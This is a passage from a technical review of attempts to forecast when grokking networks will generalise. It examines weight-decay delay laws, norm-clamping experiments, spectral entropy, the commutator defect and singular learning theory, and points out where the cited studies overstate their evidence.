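The forecast would also have to be more accurate than one that takes the step at which a run memorises its training data and adds the average delay before generalisation in earlier runs. In Sivasankar's experiments, all the networks on a given task memorised at the same checkpoint, so this method gives the same forecast as the constant guess in the table. On multiplication modulo 113, a circuit measure would need a typical error below 289 steps to improve on it.

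The test must also include runs that never generalise, and not all of them should be easy to recognise. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained 95 networks on addition modulo 97, many with an extra objective that pulled the internal representations of chosen pairs together. Of the 95 networks, 51 generalised within the training budget and 44 didn't.

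In all 51 cases, at least one of two signals crossed a threshold before the network generalised. The signals were how strongly unseen pairs clustered by their answer, and the share of the embedding's Fourier strength in its eight strongest frequencies, which had a threshold of 45%. Every network whose share exceeded 80% generalised. But one network that stalled had a share of 54% and a test accuracy of only 28% at the end of training, so an alarm set at 45% would have gone off for it too. Howe doesn't evaluate any forecast of when grokking happens.

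None of these studies applies the whole test to a circuit measure on grokking. Two other studies each meet part of it, using signals that can be computed without knowing the circuit. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, checked their forecasts on seeds left out of the fit and give a margin of about 6,000 steps either way, but all ten of their networks grokked. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, included 12 networks that didn't grok, and their method gave false alarms for half of these.

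The most demanding test so far is Howe's benchmark of 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic or images of handwritten digits. He chose the forecasting rules on one set of runs and scored them on another, under his 5% cap on false alarms. On the digits, a rule that combined several internal measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, on held-out seeds.

That rule failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs in which he had altered the training, for example by holding the weight norm fixed. The alterations disturbed the measurements that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave useful advance warning on the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms when the benchmark included failed runs that resembled successful ones.

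On modular arithmetic, where researchers know the circuit best, no forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5%. Some networks formed the right structure completely but still didn't generalise. These networks showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before their transition, so a measure of circuit growth would rate them as the most likely to generalise.

Even for the digits, Howe reports how early the warning came, but not how far a predicted step was from the actual one. He gives forecasts with a margin of error in steps only for a different change, the appearance of induction heads in small language models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow again.

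## What decides how long the delay lasts?

The delay also depends partly on how fast the memorising component fades, which measures of circuit growth leave out. In most experiments, weight decay removes this component at a speed that depends on settings the researcher chooses. Researchers might therefore be able to calculate the delay instead of waiting for a signal.

### A delay law from weight decay alone

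At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing else changed the weights, the weight norm after t steps would be about e^(−ηλt) times its starting value. Suppose the norm is N_mem when the network has memorised its training data and N_gen once it has generalised. The fall from one to the other then takes

delay = ln(N_mem / N_gen) / (ηλ)

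Most papers use the squared norm, V, which shrinks twice as fast, so the same delay is ln(V_mem / V_gen) / (2ηλ). If V falls from V_mem = 3,900 to V_gen = 300, the logarithm is ln 13, or about 2.56. With a learning rate (η) of 0.001 and a weight decay (λ) of 1, the delay is about 1,280 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, but doubling V_mem adds only about 350 steps.

The assumption that only weight decay changes the weights is doubtful, because training counteracts the decay of weights that still help to fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues' main run used the same learning rate and weight decay as this example, but its delay was about 8,600 epochs, far too long for weight decay alone to explain.

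### Tests on modular arithmetic

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how long the norm takes to fall and compares the law with 293 training runs. If the training loss stays at zero while the norm falls, the fall takes at least ln(V_mem / V_gen) / (2ηλ) steps and at most twice that. The paper also proves that this mechanism can't produce a delay unless the norm is larger at memorisation than after generalisation. In 15 runs on sparse parity, the norm was smaller at memorisation, and the networks generalised no later than they memorised.

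Their main runs trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. Over ten seeds, the delay averaged 1,000 steps, about 20% less than the plain law gives. When they varied the weight decay from 0.1 to 1, the average delay stayed within about 25% of the law. With a weight decay of 0.01, no network generalised in 15,000 steps. They conclude that there was no gap in norm to drive the change, but the "final" norm in those runs was only the norm when training stopped. If the norm had to fall eventually by the same factor as in the runs at 0.1, the law would give a delay of about 97,000 steps.

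The law was less accurate for the learning rate. It predicts that reducing the learning rate 20-fold will make the delay 20 times as long, but the average grokking time rose 119-fold, from 840 steps to 100,350. A straight line through the results explains 92% of the variance, yet it gives a grokking time of about minus 5,400 steps at the highest learning rate.

Results for other moduli and for multiplication were also mixed. The predictions below apply the plain law to the average norms:

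| Task | V at memorisation | V after grokking | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,680 | 2,086 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,320 | 950 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,010 | 585 |
| Multiplication modulo 53 | 10,431 | 257 | 1,850 | 4,280 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 1,600 | 3,320 |

For addition, the law correctly predicts shorter delays for larger moduli, but it predicts a 1.7-fold drop when the measured drop is 3.6-fold. For multiplication, the delays are more than twice as long as predicted. Truong and colleagues attribute the longer delays to the larger norms, but these account for only a small part of the difference. It is odd that the tasks differ so much, since multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime is addition with the numbers relabelled.

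To improve on guessing the average, the law also has to predict how the delay differs between seeds. In the ten runs with identical settings, the correlation between predicted and measured delays is 0.02. One network memorised late, with a squared norm of only 2,256, so its predicted delay was the shortest of the ten, at 988 steps. Its actual delay was 1,000 steps, exactly the average. Test accuracy was available only every 200 steps, which makes the comparison less precise, but there is no sign that the norm predicted which seeds would have shorter delays.

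Truong and colleagues also turned the law into a way to forecast the delay soon after memorisation. The method fits a decay curve to the norm over the next 50 to 100 steps and extrapolates to where it will level off. Over 60 seeds, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts overestimated the delay. The delay itself varied by only about 19% between seeds (one standard deviation), so always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about 15%. The extrapolation is also a long one, because at the rate they measured, only about 13% of the norm's fall happens in the first 100 steps.

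### Forecasting delays under new settings

A second paper from the same group gives a better forecast. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replace the final norm with the norm at which test accuracy reaches 99%, and measure how fast the norm really shrinks. Their law is

delay = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

where V* is the squared norm at the transition and κ is the measured rate of shrinkage as a fraction of the plain rate. In one-layer transformers, κ was about 0.24, so the norm shrank about four times more slowly than under weight decay alone.

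This conflicts with the group's first paper, which reported that AdamW, the optimiser in nearly all these experiments, speeds up the shrinkage by 41%. That figure compares the rate for the squared norm with the plain rate for the norm itself. When both rates are for the same quantity, the shrinkage measured in the first paper is about 30% slower than the plain rate. The papers also fitted different curves, since only the first allowed for the norm levelling off.

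In the main setting, V_mem was about 11,900, V* was 2,501 and κ was 0.252, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. The networks generalised while the squared norm was still about five times its final value of about 475. The plain law overestimates both how fast the norm falls and how far it must fall before the networks generalise, and these errors partly cancel.

Truong and colleagues took κ and V* from that one setting and predicted the delays of 26 other runs with different learning rates and weight decays. The delays varied 41-fold, and the average error was 17.7%, about as large as the variation between seeds under the same settings. On a wider set of 46 runs, which also varied the architecture and the modulus, the error was 23.3%, rising to 67% for addition modulo 53.

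This is a real forecast, because its constants were fixed on one set of runs and tested on others. But much of its success probably comes from the term ηλ. In one-layer transformers, the ratio of V* to V_mem varied by only about 14% between settings, so the predicted delay is close to 3.1/(ηλ). A researcher could get a similar prediction by timing one run and rescaling its delay for the new ηλ, without measuring the norm.

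The norm also can't be the whole mechanism. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor makes the network more or less confident but leaves its top-ranked answer roughly unchanged. To give different answers, the network has to change the direction of its weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. By the time the networks generalised in the main setting, their weights had turned about 47° from their direction at memorisation. The norm settled about four times faster than the direction.

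### Holding the norm fixed

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a third paper from Truong and colleagues, shows that a network can generalise without its weight norm falling. In another of their papers, they froze the norm at memorisation in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six generalised, and their weights turned by only about 12°, while all three untreated runs generalised. Taken alone, those results suggest that the norm has to fall.

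These experiments used a two-layer network without attention, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Left alone, the networks generalised when their norm was about 54.6. The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting weights, and after memorisation rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The median grokking times over 16 seeds were:

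| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (85%) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (100%) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (115%) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (130%) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so generalisation doesn't require a particular one. In a finer sweep from 85% to 125%, the grokking time was proportional to e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, so each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the time. At 130%, the time grew more slowly than this formula predicts.

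Raising the clamped norm from 85% to 130% made grokking take about 19 times as long, whereas an eightfold change in learning rate changed the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. This comparison understates the learning rate's effect in ordinary training, where it also helps set how fast the norm shrinks. In networks trained without the clamp and with a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold.

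The exponential explains why a norm that isn't required can still look like a threshold. At a high norm, a network would take so long to generalise that weight decay lowers the norm first. Freely trained networks therefore generalise within a narrow range of norms, which varied by only 1–2% as the training share rose from 30% to 65%. The exponential also explains why some frozen runs failed, since their norm was about 2.2 times the value at which free runs generalised, far above anything in the table. Even at 130% of that value, no network at the lowest learning rate generalised before step 20,000, so in a shorter experiment none of these networks would have generalised.

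Rescaling the weights once, rather than clamping their norm, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back. Networks clamped below 100% generalised no sooner than unclamped networks that reached the same norm through stronger weight decay. The long delays at high norms are the only effect of the clamp that stronger weight decay can't reproduce.

### What layer normalisation changes

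Many transformers include layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a standard size. Doubling the weights that produce those activations therefore barely changes the output, so a large part of the total weight norm has little bearing on what the network computes.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that, in a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as the share of data used for training changed. The norm of the unembedding, which comes after the last normalisation and so still sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by up to a factor of two, but so did holding other groups of weights above theirs, so no single norm controlled the timing.

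After the researchers removed layer normalisation, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, but twice as steeply. Grokking took 718 steps at 85% of the usual norm, 6,608 at 100% and 73,966 at 115%. A forecaster therefore can't apply the exponent from one architecture to another.

### Proofs for simpler models

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that weight decay of very small strength λ splits training into two stages for a broad class of losses. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions that fit the training data equally well. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift through this set towards smaller norms. Boursier and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that test loss will improve during the drift. The theorem also doesn't cover the networks described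 above, because it assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. That assumption fails under cross-entropy, because a network that gets every training answer right can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights.

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove the whole sequence, including the eventual generalisation, for ridge regression. This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights (weight decay). When there are more features than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training prediction. Their random starting values still make predictions on new inputs worse, and only weight decay removes these values.

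If the features are random, m is their number, n is the number of examples and ν² is the variance of the starting weights, the test error can't fall to ε before step

ln((m − n)ν² / (8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

With 1,000 features, 100 examples, a variance of 1, a target error of 0.01, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formulas for training and test error imply that the model fits the training data by about step 1,500 and generalises at about step 12,000. Making weight decay ten times weaker delays generalisation to about step 120,000 but doesn't change when the model fits the training data.

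The formula has the same form as the delay law, a logarithm divided by about 2ηλ. That form is justified here because the harmful weights don't help fit the training data, so the training loss never slows their decay. In modular addition, the training loss does slow the decay until the generalising circuit takes over. A delay law for such networks therefore has to include how quickly that circuit takes over, which κ can represent only as a measured average.

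### When forgetting isn't the slow part

The delay can also come from slow learning of the rule. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one weak feature that always reveals the answer and many noise features. The model quickly fits much of its training data using the noise. The model's weight on the useful feature is the product of two trained numbers, so it grows slowly while both are small.

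Suppose there are 400 examples and 360 noise features, the useful feature is a hundredth the size of the noise, and its contribution starts at 1% of the required value. Without weight decay, the formula predicts that the model will reach 95% test accuracy after about 3,100 units of training time. A weight decay of 0.0001 raises this to about 3,900, and above about 0.00017 the model never reaches 95%. More weight decay lengthens the delay in this example, which is the opposite of what the norm law predicts.

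Penalties on other properties of the weights can produce grokking too. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites experiments by Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau in which the penalty favoured sparse weights (most of them zero) or low-rank ones (tables built from a few repeated patterns). The ordinary weight norm often grew while those networks generalised, so a law based on its decline would not apply. Part of the law may still hold, because Xu and colleagues credit Notsawo and others with showing that, for penalties in general, the length of the slow phase is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is now the strength of that penalty. The quantity to track still depends on the penalty and on the kind of solution that works for the task.

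### What a forecaster must know beforehand

The learning rate and weight decay are known before training, and anyone can measure V_mem once the network has memorised its data. The norm at which it will generalise, V*, has to be obtained another way. In the clamping experiments, it came from a finished run on the same task. For their forecasts, Truong and colleagues took both V* and κ from finished runs in another setting.

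It is reasonable to apply the weight norm at grokking from one set-up to another only if the two are similar. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, this norm barely changed with the learning rate or the share of the data used for training, but it was about 49 with a weight decay of 3 and 63 with a weight decay of 0.3. It also rose from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97.

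The forecaster also needs a separate reason to expect generalisation. Weight decay acts on every network that has memorised its data, including those with too little data to learn the rule, so the law can predict a generalisation time for a network that will never generalise. On present evidence, the law is most useful for setting a training budget for a new learning rate or weight decay, after at least one similar network has already grokked.

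## Do signals that need no knowledge of the circuit predict better?

Circuit measures and the delay law depend on earlier work on the same or a similar task. Several groups have therefore looked for early signs of generalisation that anyone could measure on an unfamiliar task from the training loss, the weights or the activations.

### Oscillations in the training loss

The proposal that takes the least computation uses only the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the loss often oscillates in networks that grok. They asked whether early oscillations could show which settings will lead to generalisation, so that researchers don't have to train every candidate network to the end.

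They measure the oscillations by their spectral energy, which is the total squared size of the waves in the loss curve's Fourier transform. With the average removed, this amounts to the variance of the loss. If the loss alternates between 0.02 above and 0.02 below its trend, the variance is 0.0004, and doubling the swings quadruples it. The paper is inconsistent about which waves count, because its abstract refers to low-frequency waves but the method is meant to remove slow changes and keep fast ones.

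Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects. They compared the energy in the first 400 steps with test accuracy at step 10,000 across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. Plots of the two over this grid looked similar for several training-set sizes. One network, trained on half the table, memorised its training data in under 300 steps, so the signal is available almost as soon as the plateau begins.

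The oscillations may arise because the loss curves steeply in some directions. Suppose the loss along one direction is cx²/2, where c is the curvature. A training step of size s then multiplies x by 1 − cs. If cs is 0.5, x halves, but if cs is 2.5, x changes sign and becomes 1.5 times as large, so the step raises the loss. Notsawo and colleagues picture the network bouncing between the steep sides of a valley while it moves slowly along the floor. They link this to slingshots, cycles of stable and unstable training that Thilak and colleagues had found to accompany grokking. Large spikes aren't necessary for generalisation, though. When Notsawo and colleagues capped the size of the gradient, the spikes shrank and the networks still generalised, but took longer.

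This is hard to assess as a forecast. Notsawo and colleagues don't set an alarm threshold, so there are no hits or false alarms to count. They also accept that more oscillation could go with either better or worse generalisation, so the direction of the prediction is unclear. And the learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the useful comparison is between networks that share the same settings but differ in whether they grok.

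The cut-off at 10,000 steps also affects which networks count as failures. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the grokking time on modular addition:

grokking time = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ × r^(−7.73) + 1,443

Here r is the share of the data used for training. Its unit isn't stated, but only a percentage produces sensible times. The formula gives about 1,500 steps with 50% of the data, 5,600 with 30% and 97,000 with 20%. A network trained on 20% would therefore usually count as a failure at step 10,000, regardless of its earlier loss. Unlike the oscillations, this curve predicts when a network will generalise, but it needs earlier runs and doesn't account for differences between seeds.

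### When the order of two updates matters

Xu measures the commutator defect. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes one training step on a batch A and then one on another batch B. Xu then returns to the same starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the sizes of the first step on A and the first step on B.

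Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 2. The gradient (the slope of the loss) is 2 on batch A and 3 on batch B. If the weight rises by 1, the gradient rises by 1 on A and by 3 on B. With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B takes the weight to 1.8 and then 1.56. Training on B and then A takes it to 1.7 and then 1.53. The defect is the difference between the end points, 0.03, divided by the product of the first step sizes, 0.2 × 0.3, which gives 0.5. If the gradients didn't change with the weight, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero.

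The defect therefore depends on both how sharply the loss curves and how large the gradients are. If both gradients in the example were ten times smaller but changed with the weight at the same rates, the defect would be 5 instead of 0.5. Gradients can shrink as a network fits its training data, so some of the rise in the defect may come from memorisation.

Xu tested the defect on two tasks with no known circuit. In the first, the network reads a string of 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth at every position, after training on only 50 strings. In the second, SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, after training on 2,048 examples. Xu used a different kind of transformer for each task and varied the learning rate widely. Every 100 to 500 steps, Xu measured the defect on five pairs of batches and took the median. The alarm goes off when the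 median exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

On the bracket task, 15 of 16 networks grokked, and the alarm went off before grokking in all 15. On SCAN, 12 of 13 networks grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth, so the often-quoted result of 11 out of 11 omits a miss. The lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

### An early alarm with no date

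In 13 of the 26 runs with an alarm, it went off in the first tenth of the time to grokking. That is a very long warning, but it says little about when the change will come. These runs from Xu's experiments show the problem:

| Task | Learning rate | Step of alarm | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Brackets | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
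| Brackets | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |

Two SCAN networks with the same learning rate and alarm step grokked 12,000 steps apart. Among the bracket networks with a learning rate of 0.0001, the one with the earliest alarm grokked last.

Xu nevertheless proposes a power law for the lead time. For SCAN it is

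lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

and it explains 99% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Most of this agreement follows from the definition of lead time, which is the grokking step minus the alarm step. When the alarm comes early, the lead time is almost the same number as the grokking step, so the two are bound to agree.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose a worthless alarm always went off at step 1,000, whatever the network was doing. For the 11 SCAN runs in Xu's fit, its lead times would follow a power law with an exponent of 1.21 that explains 98.5% of the variance. Xu also argues that an exponent above 1 makes the defect more useful in slow runs, but the worthless alarm's exponent is above 1 too.

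Comparing the alarm step with the grokking step avoids the overlap. In a fit to Xu's runs on a logarithmic scale, the alarm step explains about 56% of the variance in the grokking step on SCAN and about 46% on the bracket task. Part of this relationship comes from the learning rate, because a lower rate slows training and delays both events.

The power law is also hard to forecast with, because the unknown grokking step appears on both sides of the equation. On SCAN, an alarm at step 1,500 is consistent with grokking at about step 4,700 or about step 29,000. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began.

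### How firm the warning is

The lead times depend heavily on how Xu defines grokking. The figures above date it to when a network reaches 98% test accuracy on three consecutive evaluations, while a second analysis uses the first evaluation at or above 95%. For the three bracket seeds with a learning rate of 0.001, the second definition cuts the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800. For the three SCAN seeds with a learning rate of 0.0001, the average falls from about 5,800 to 2,000. One bracket network first passed 98% at step 900, when its alarm went off, but didn't stay there until step 11,900. Its lead is 11,000 steps if grokking requires staying above 98%, and zero if passing it once is enough.

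Xu also trained six networks without weight decay as controls and reports no false positives. This means that none of the controls grokked, not that none set off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that didn't grok. If the defect grew as much, those networks would have met the alarm rule's requirement of a tenfold rise, though not necessarily its minimum of 20.

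Some of the evidence comes from interventions. On the bracket task, a single push in the direction associated with the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeatedly adding a little noise brought it forward. Neither the push nor the noise affected modular arithmetic. Xu also removed or penalised the parts of each update that lay outside the few directions in which the weights normally move. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. But restricting a network to a few directions could slow its learning for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence that the defect itself matters.

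Xu's experiments also show that a general signal can fail on a new task. Another measure, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction, began to decrease before grokking on the bracket task and modular arithmetic, but on SCAN it was still rising when the network generalised.

### The entropy of the activations

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. Truong and colleagues, the group that proposed the delay law, record the last layer's activations on 512 training examples and find the directions in which these vary independently. If p_k is the share of the variance along direction k, and there are d directions, the normalised entropy is

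H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

It is 1 if all directions carry equal shares and 0 if one direction carries everything. With four directions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.68.

Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 while test accuracy stayed low, and the networks grokked at step 14,360 on average. A network would have an entropy of 0.61 if it used about 19 of its 128 directions equally. The fall in entropy is consistent with the growth of a Fourier circuit that uses only a few waves.

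They describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that every network crossed before it generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. But 0.609 is the average entropy at which the networks grokked, and individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy falls steadily, the network that grokked at 0.654 did so before reaching the threshold. Three of a further five networks were also still above 0.609 when they grokked.

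The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. The alarm came before grokking in all ten networks. When the task was combining permutations of five objects, networks grokked much sooner, and the alarm came first in only five of ten. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to a detection window that was too long for such short runs.

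### A 4% error and a margin of 6,000 steps

Truong and colleagues also use entropy to forecast the number of steps left. Their formula is

steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

An entropy of 0.75 gives about 9,700 steps, 0.70 gives about 4,700 and 0.65 gives about 1,300. The reported average error is 4.1%, but the 95% margin is about 6,000 steps either way.

The two figures differ so much because they describe forecasts made at different times. The 4.1% is the error one step before grokking, as a percentage of the grokking step. For a network that groks at step 14,360, that is about 590 steps. Simply predicting at that point that the network was about to grok would have been wrong by one step. The margin of 6,000 steps covers forecasts made throughout the plateau, so it is a better guide to what the method can do.

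Truong and colleagues also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast that came within 20% of the true grokking step. That forecast can be identified only after the network groks. A fixed guess equal to the average grokking step would also come within 20% for some networks, and it could be made before training starts.

The forecast may still be somewhat better than a constant guess. Its typical error is about 3,000 steps, while individual networks differed from the average grokking step by about 4,000, judging by the uncertainty Truong and colleagues give for that average. The comparison is rough, because the 3,000-step error includes easy forecasts made just before grokking, and slow networks contribute more forecasts than fast ones. But all ten networks had the same settings, so the entropy seems to contain some information about differences between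 seeds. That would make it better than Sivasankar's synchronisation measure, which mostly did worse than a constant guess.

Truong and colleagues compared entropy with other predictors, including the weight norm and training accuracy. Entropy did best, explaining about 51% of the variance in the steps left, while the weight norm explained 7%. They didn't include the number of steps already taken, an obvious predictor because the steps left fall as training goes on.

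### Entropy collapse without generalisation

A fall in entropy doesn't guarantee generalisation. Truong and colleagues trained a simpler network without attention on addition modulo 41. It memorised its training data within 500 steps, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task grokked at about step 1,600.

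A measure based on the known circuit could distinguish the two networks. Truong and colleagues checked how closely the main directions in the activations matched Fourier waves. The match stayed near zero in the simpler network (its highest correlation was 0.052) and grew in the transformer. They suggest that networks without attention may be poorly suited to learning waves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because other networks without attention, including those in their own experiments with a fixed weight norm, do grok on modular addition.

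Truong and colleagues tested whether entropy affects the delay by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example during training, which kept the entropy from falling normally. Grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual path, it came 8,300 steps later. But mixing activations also changes the gradients, as they acknowledge, so the extra delay may not be due to entropy alone.

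The timing of such signals also varies between architectures. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses substantially. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this to 25%. A warning threshold calibrated on the first network could easily be reached too late in the second.

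You also may not be able to tell from the rank at the moment of grokking which kind of solution a network is approaching. Truong held the weight norm at different levels in networks without attention. At two neighbouring levels, the ranks were about 46 and 48 at grokking. After much longer training, one was still about 42 and the other had fallen to about 12.

### How degenerate a solution is

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights compute the same function. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) defines it using V(ε), the volume of weights that are near a solution and have loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks approximately in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient.

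If the loss is x² + y², the weights with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 0.5. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the circle's area 100-fold but the strip's only tenfold. A low λ therefore means a degenerate solution, where the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much.

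The theory says that a solution's statistical cost, called its free energy, is approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss per example and n is the number of examples. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient becomes overwhelmingly more probable as n grows. With 1,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 2, the odds are about a million to one, leaving aside smaller terms.

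This resembles the argument from circuit efficiency, with the room around a solution in place of its weight norm. But n is the number of examples, not training steps, and the theory describes an ideal statistical learner. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the coefficient to address which solution is preferred, but not when training moves to it, which depends on the details of optimisation.

For two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, Cullen and colleagues derive the coefficient exactly under certain conditions. On addition modulo p, each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the result unchanged, so one of the 3p directions is redundant. Each neuron therefore adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, or 34 when p is 23, and a solution that uses fewer distinct neurons has a lower coefficient. In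 their experiments, estimates from the training data alone followed the onset of generalisation. The coefficient could therefore help detect the change without a test set, but this result does not show that it can predict the change in advance.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the coefficient can explain when networks grok. The idea comes from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. He estimated the coefficient before and after grokking with a random walk around the weights that favours low loss, and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the grokking delay.

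The fitted line sloped downwards and explained little of the variance. Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but his formula predicts an upward slope if its temperature term is positive, as in chemistry. A reaction rate also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies, and he leaves measuring that barrier to future work. In a second experiment, on small networks that go through several sudden changes, the direction of the slope depended on how he detected the changes, and he judged the result inconclusive.

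Even a close fit on modular addition wouldn't have given a forecast, because the calculation requires the coefficient after grokking, which isn't available during the plateau, and it leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok.

### Alarms on runs that never grok

Wang and colleagues, in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report hits, false alarms and lead times together. They record the probability a transformer assigns to the right answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarise the distribution of those probabilities with 19 numbers. They then fit a linear rule to how these numbers change over short stretches of training. When the rule fits badly, the network's outputs are changing less regularly, and Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of an approaching transition.

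This method gave false alarms in half of the 12 modular-addition networks that didn't grok, using a rule that requires the misfit to exceed ten times its usual level for two stretches in a row. The same rule caught four of the five networks that did grok, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426). A looser rule caught all five but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12. A stricter rule reduced the false alarms to three but caught only two of the five.

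The misfit ranks networks better than you would expect from these numbers. A randomly chosen network that grokked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 93% of the time. But on a second group of seeds, the chosen rule flagged none of the networks that grokked. So a signal can separate the two groups quite well and still give no usable alarm threshold.

The weight norm separated the groups better than the misfit did. When Wang and colleagues scored each run by each signal's highest value, the norm ranked 98% of pairs correctly and the misfit only 41%. But the networks differed in weight decay, so the norm may partly reflect a setting the researcher already knows. When the team matched the false-alarm rates on one group of seeds and tested the alarms on another, the norm's alarm never went off. The misfit's alarm caught three-quarters of the networks that grokked, but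 with a median lead of only 274 steps.

Wang and colleagues also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm went off. In ten runs, this didn't reliably speed up generalisation compared with halving the rate at fixed or random times, and one run failed.

Truong describes the ILDR signal as a ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them, computed from the network's internal representations of held-out examples. It rises when representations of examples with the same answer move closer together and those of examples with different answers move apart. It can be computed without knowing the algorithm, but like test accuracy, it requires labelled examples outside the training set.

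Some general measures change only after grokking. Truong cites work by Tang and colleagues in which a loop in the shape of the embedding became apparent about 1,000 steps after test accuracy had risen. Truong also cites Prakash and Martin, who found that with much longer training, test accuracy can fall back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect. Some of the measures they compared, which included the weight norm, the sparsity of the activations and the entropy of the weights, did not register this fall.

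### Broader reach, less knowledge

Truong and colleagues tracked a general signal, entropy, alongside a circuit measure, the match with Fourier waves, in five transformers trained on modular addition. Before grokking, entropy tended to fall as the match rose, with an average correlation of −0.82. This fits the idea that falling entropy reflects the growth of the Fourier circuit in these networks, although any two quantities that drift steadily during the plateau will be correlated.

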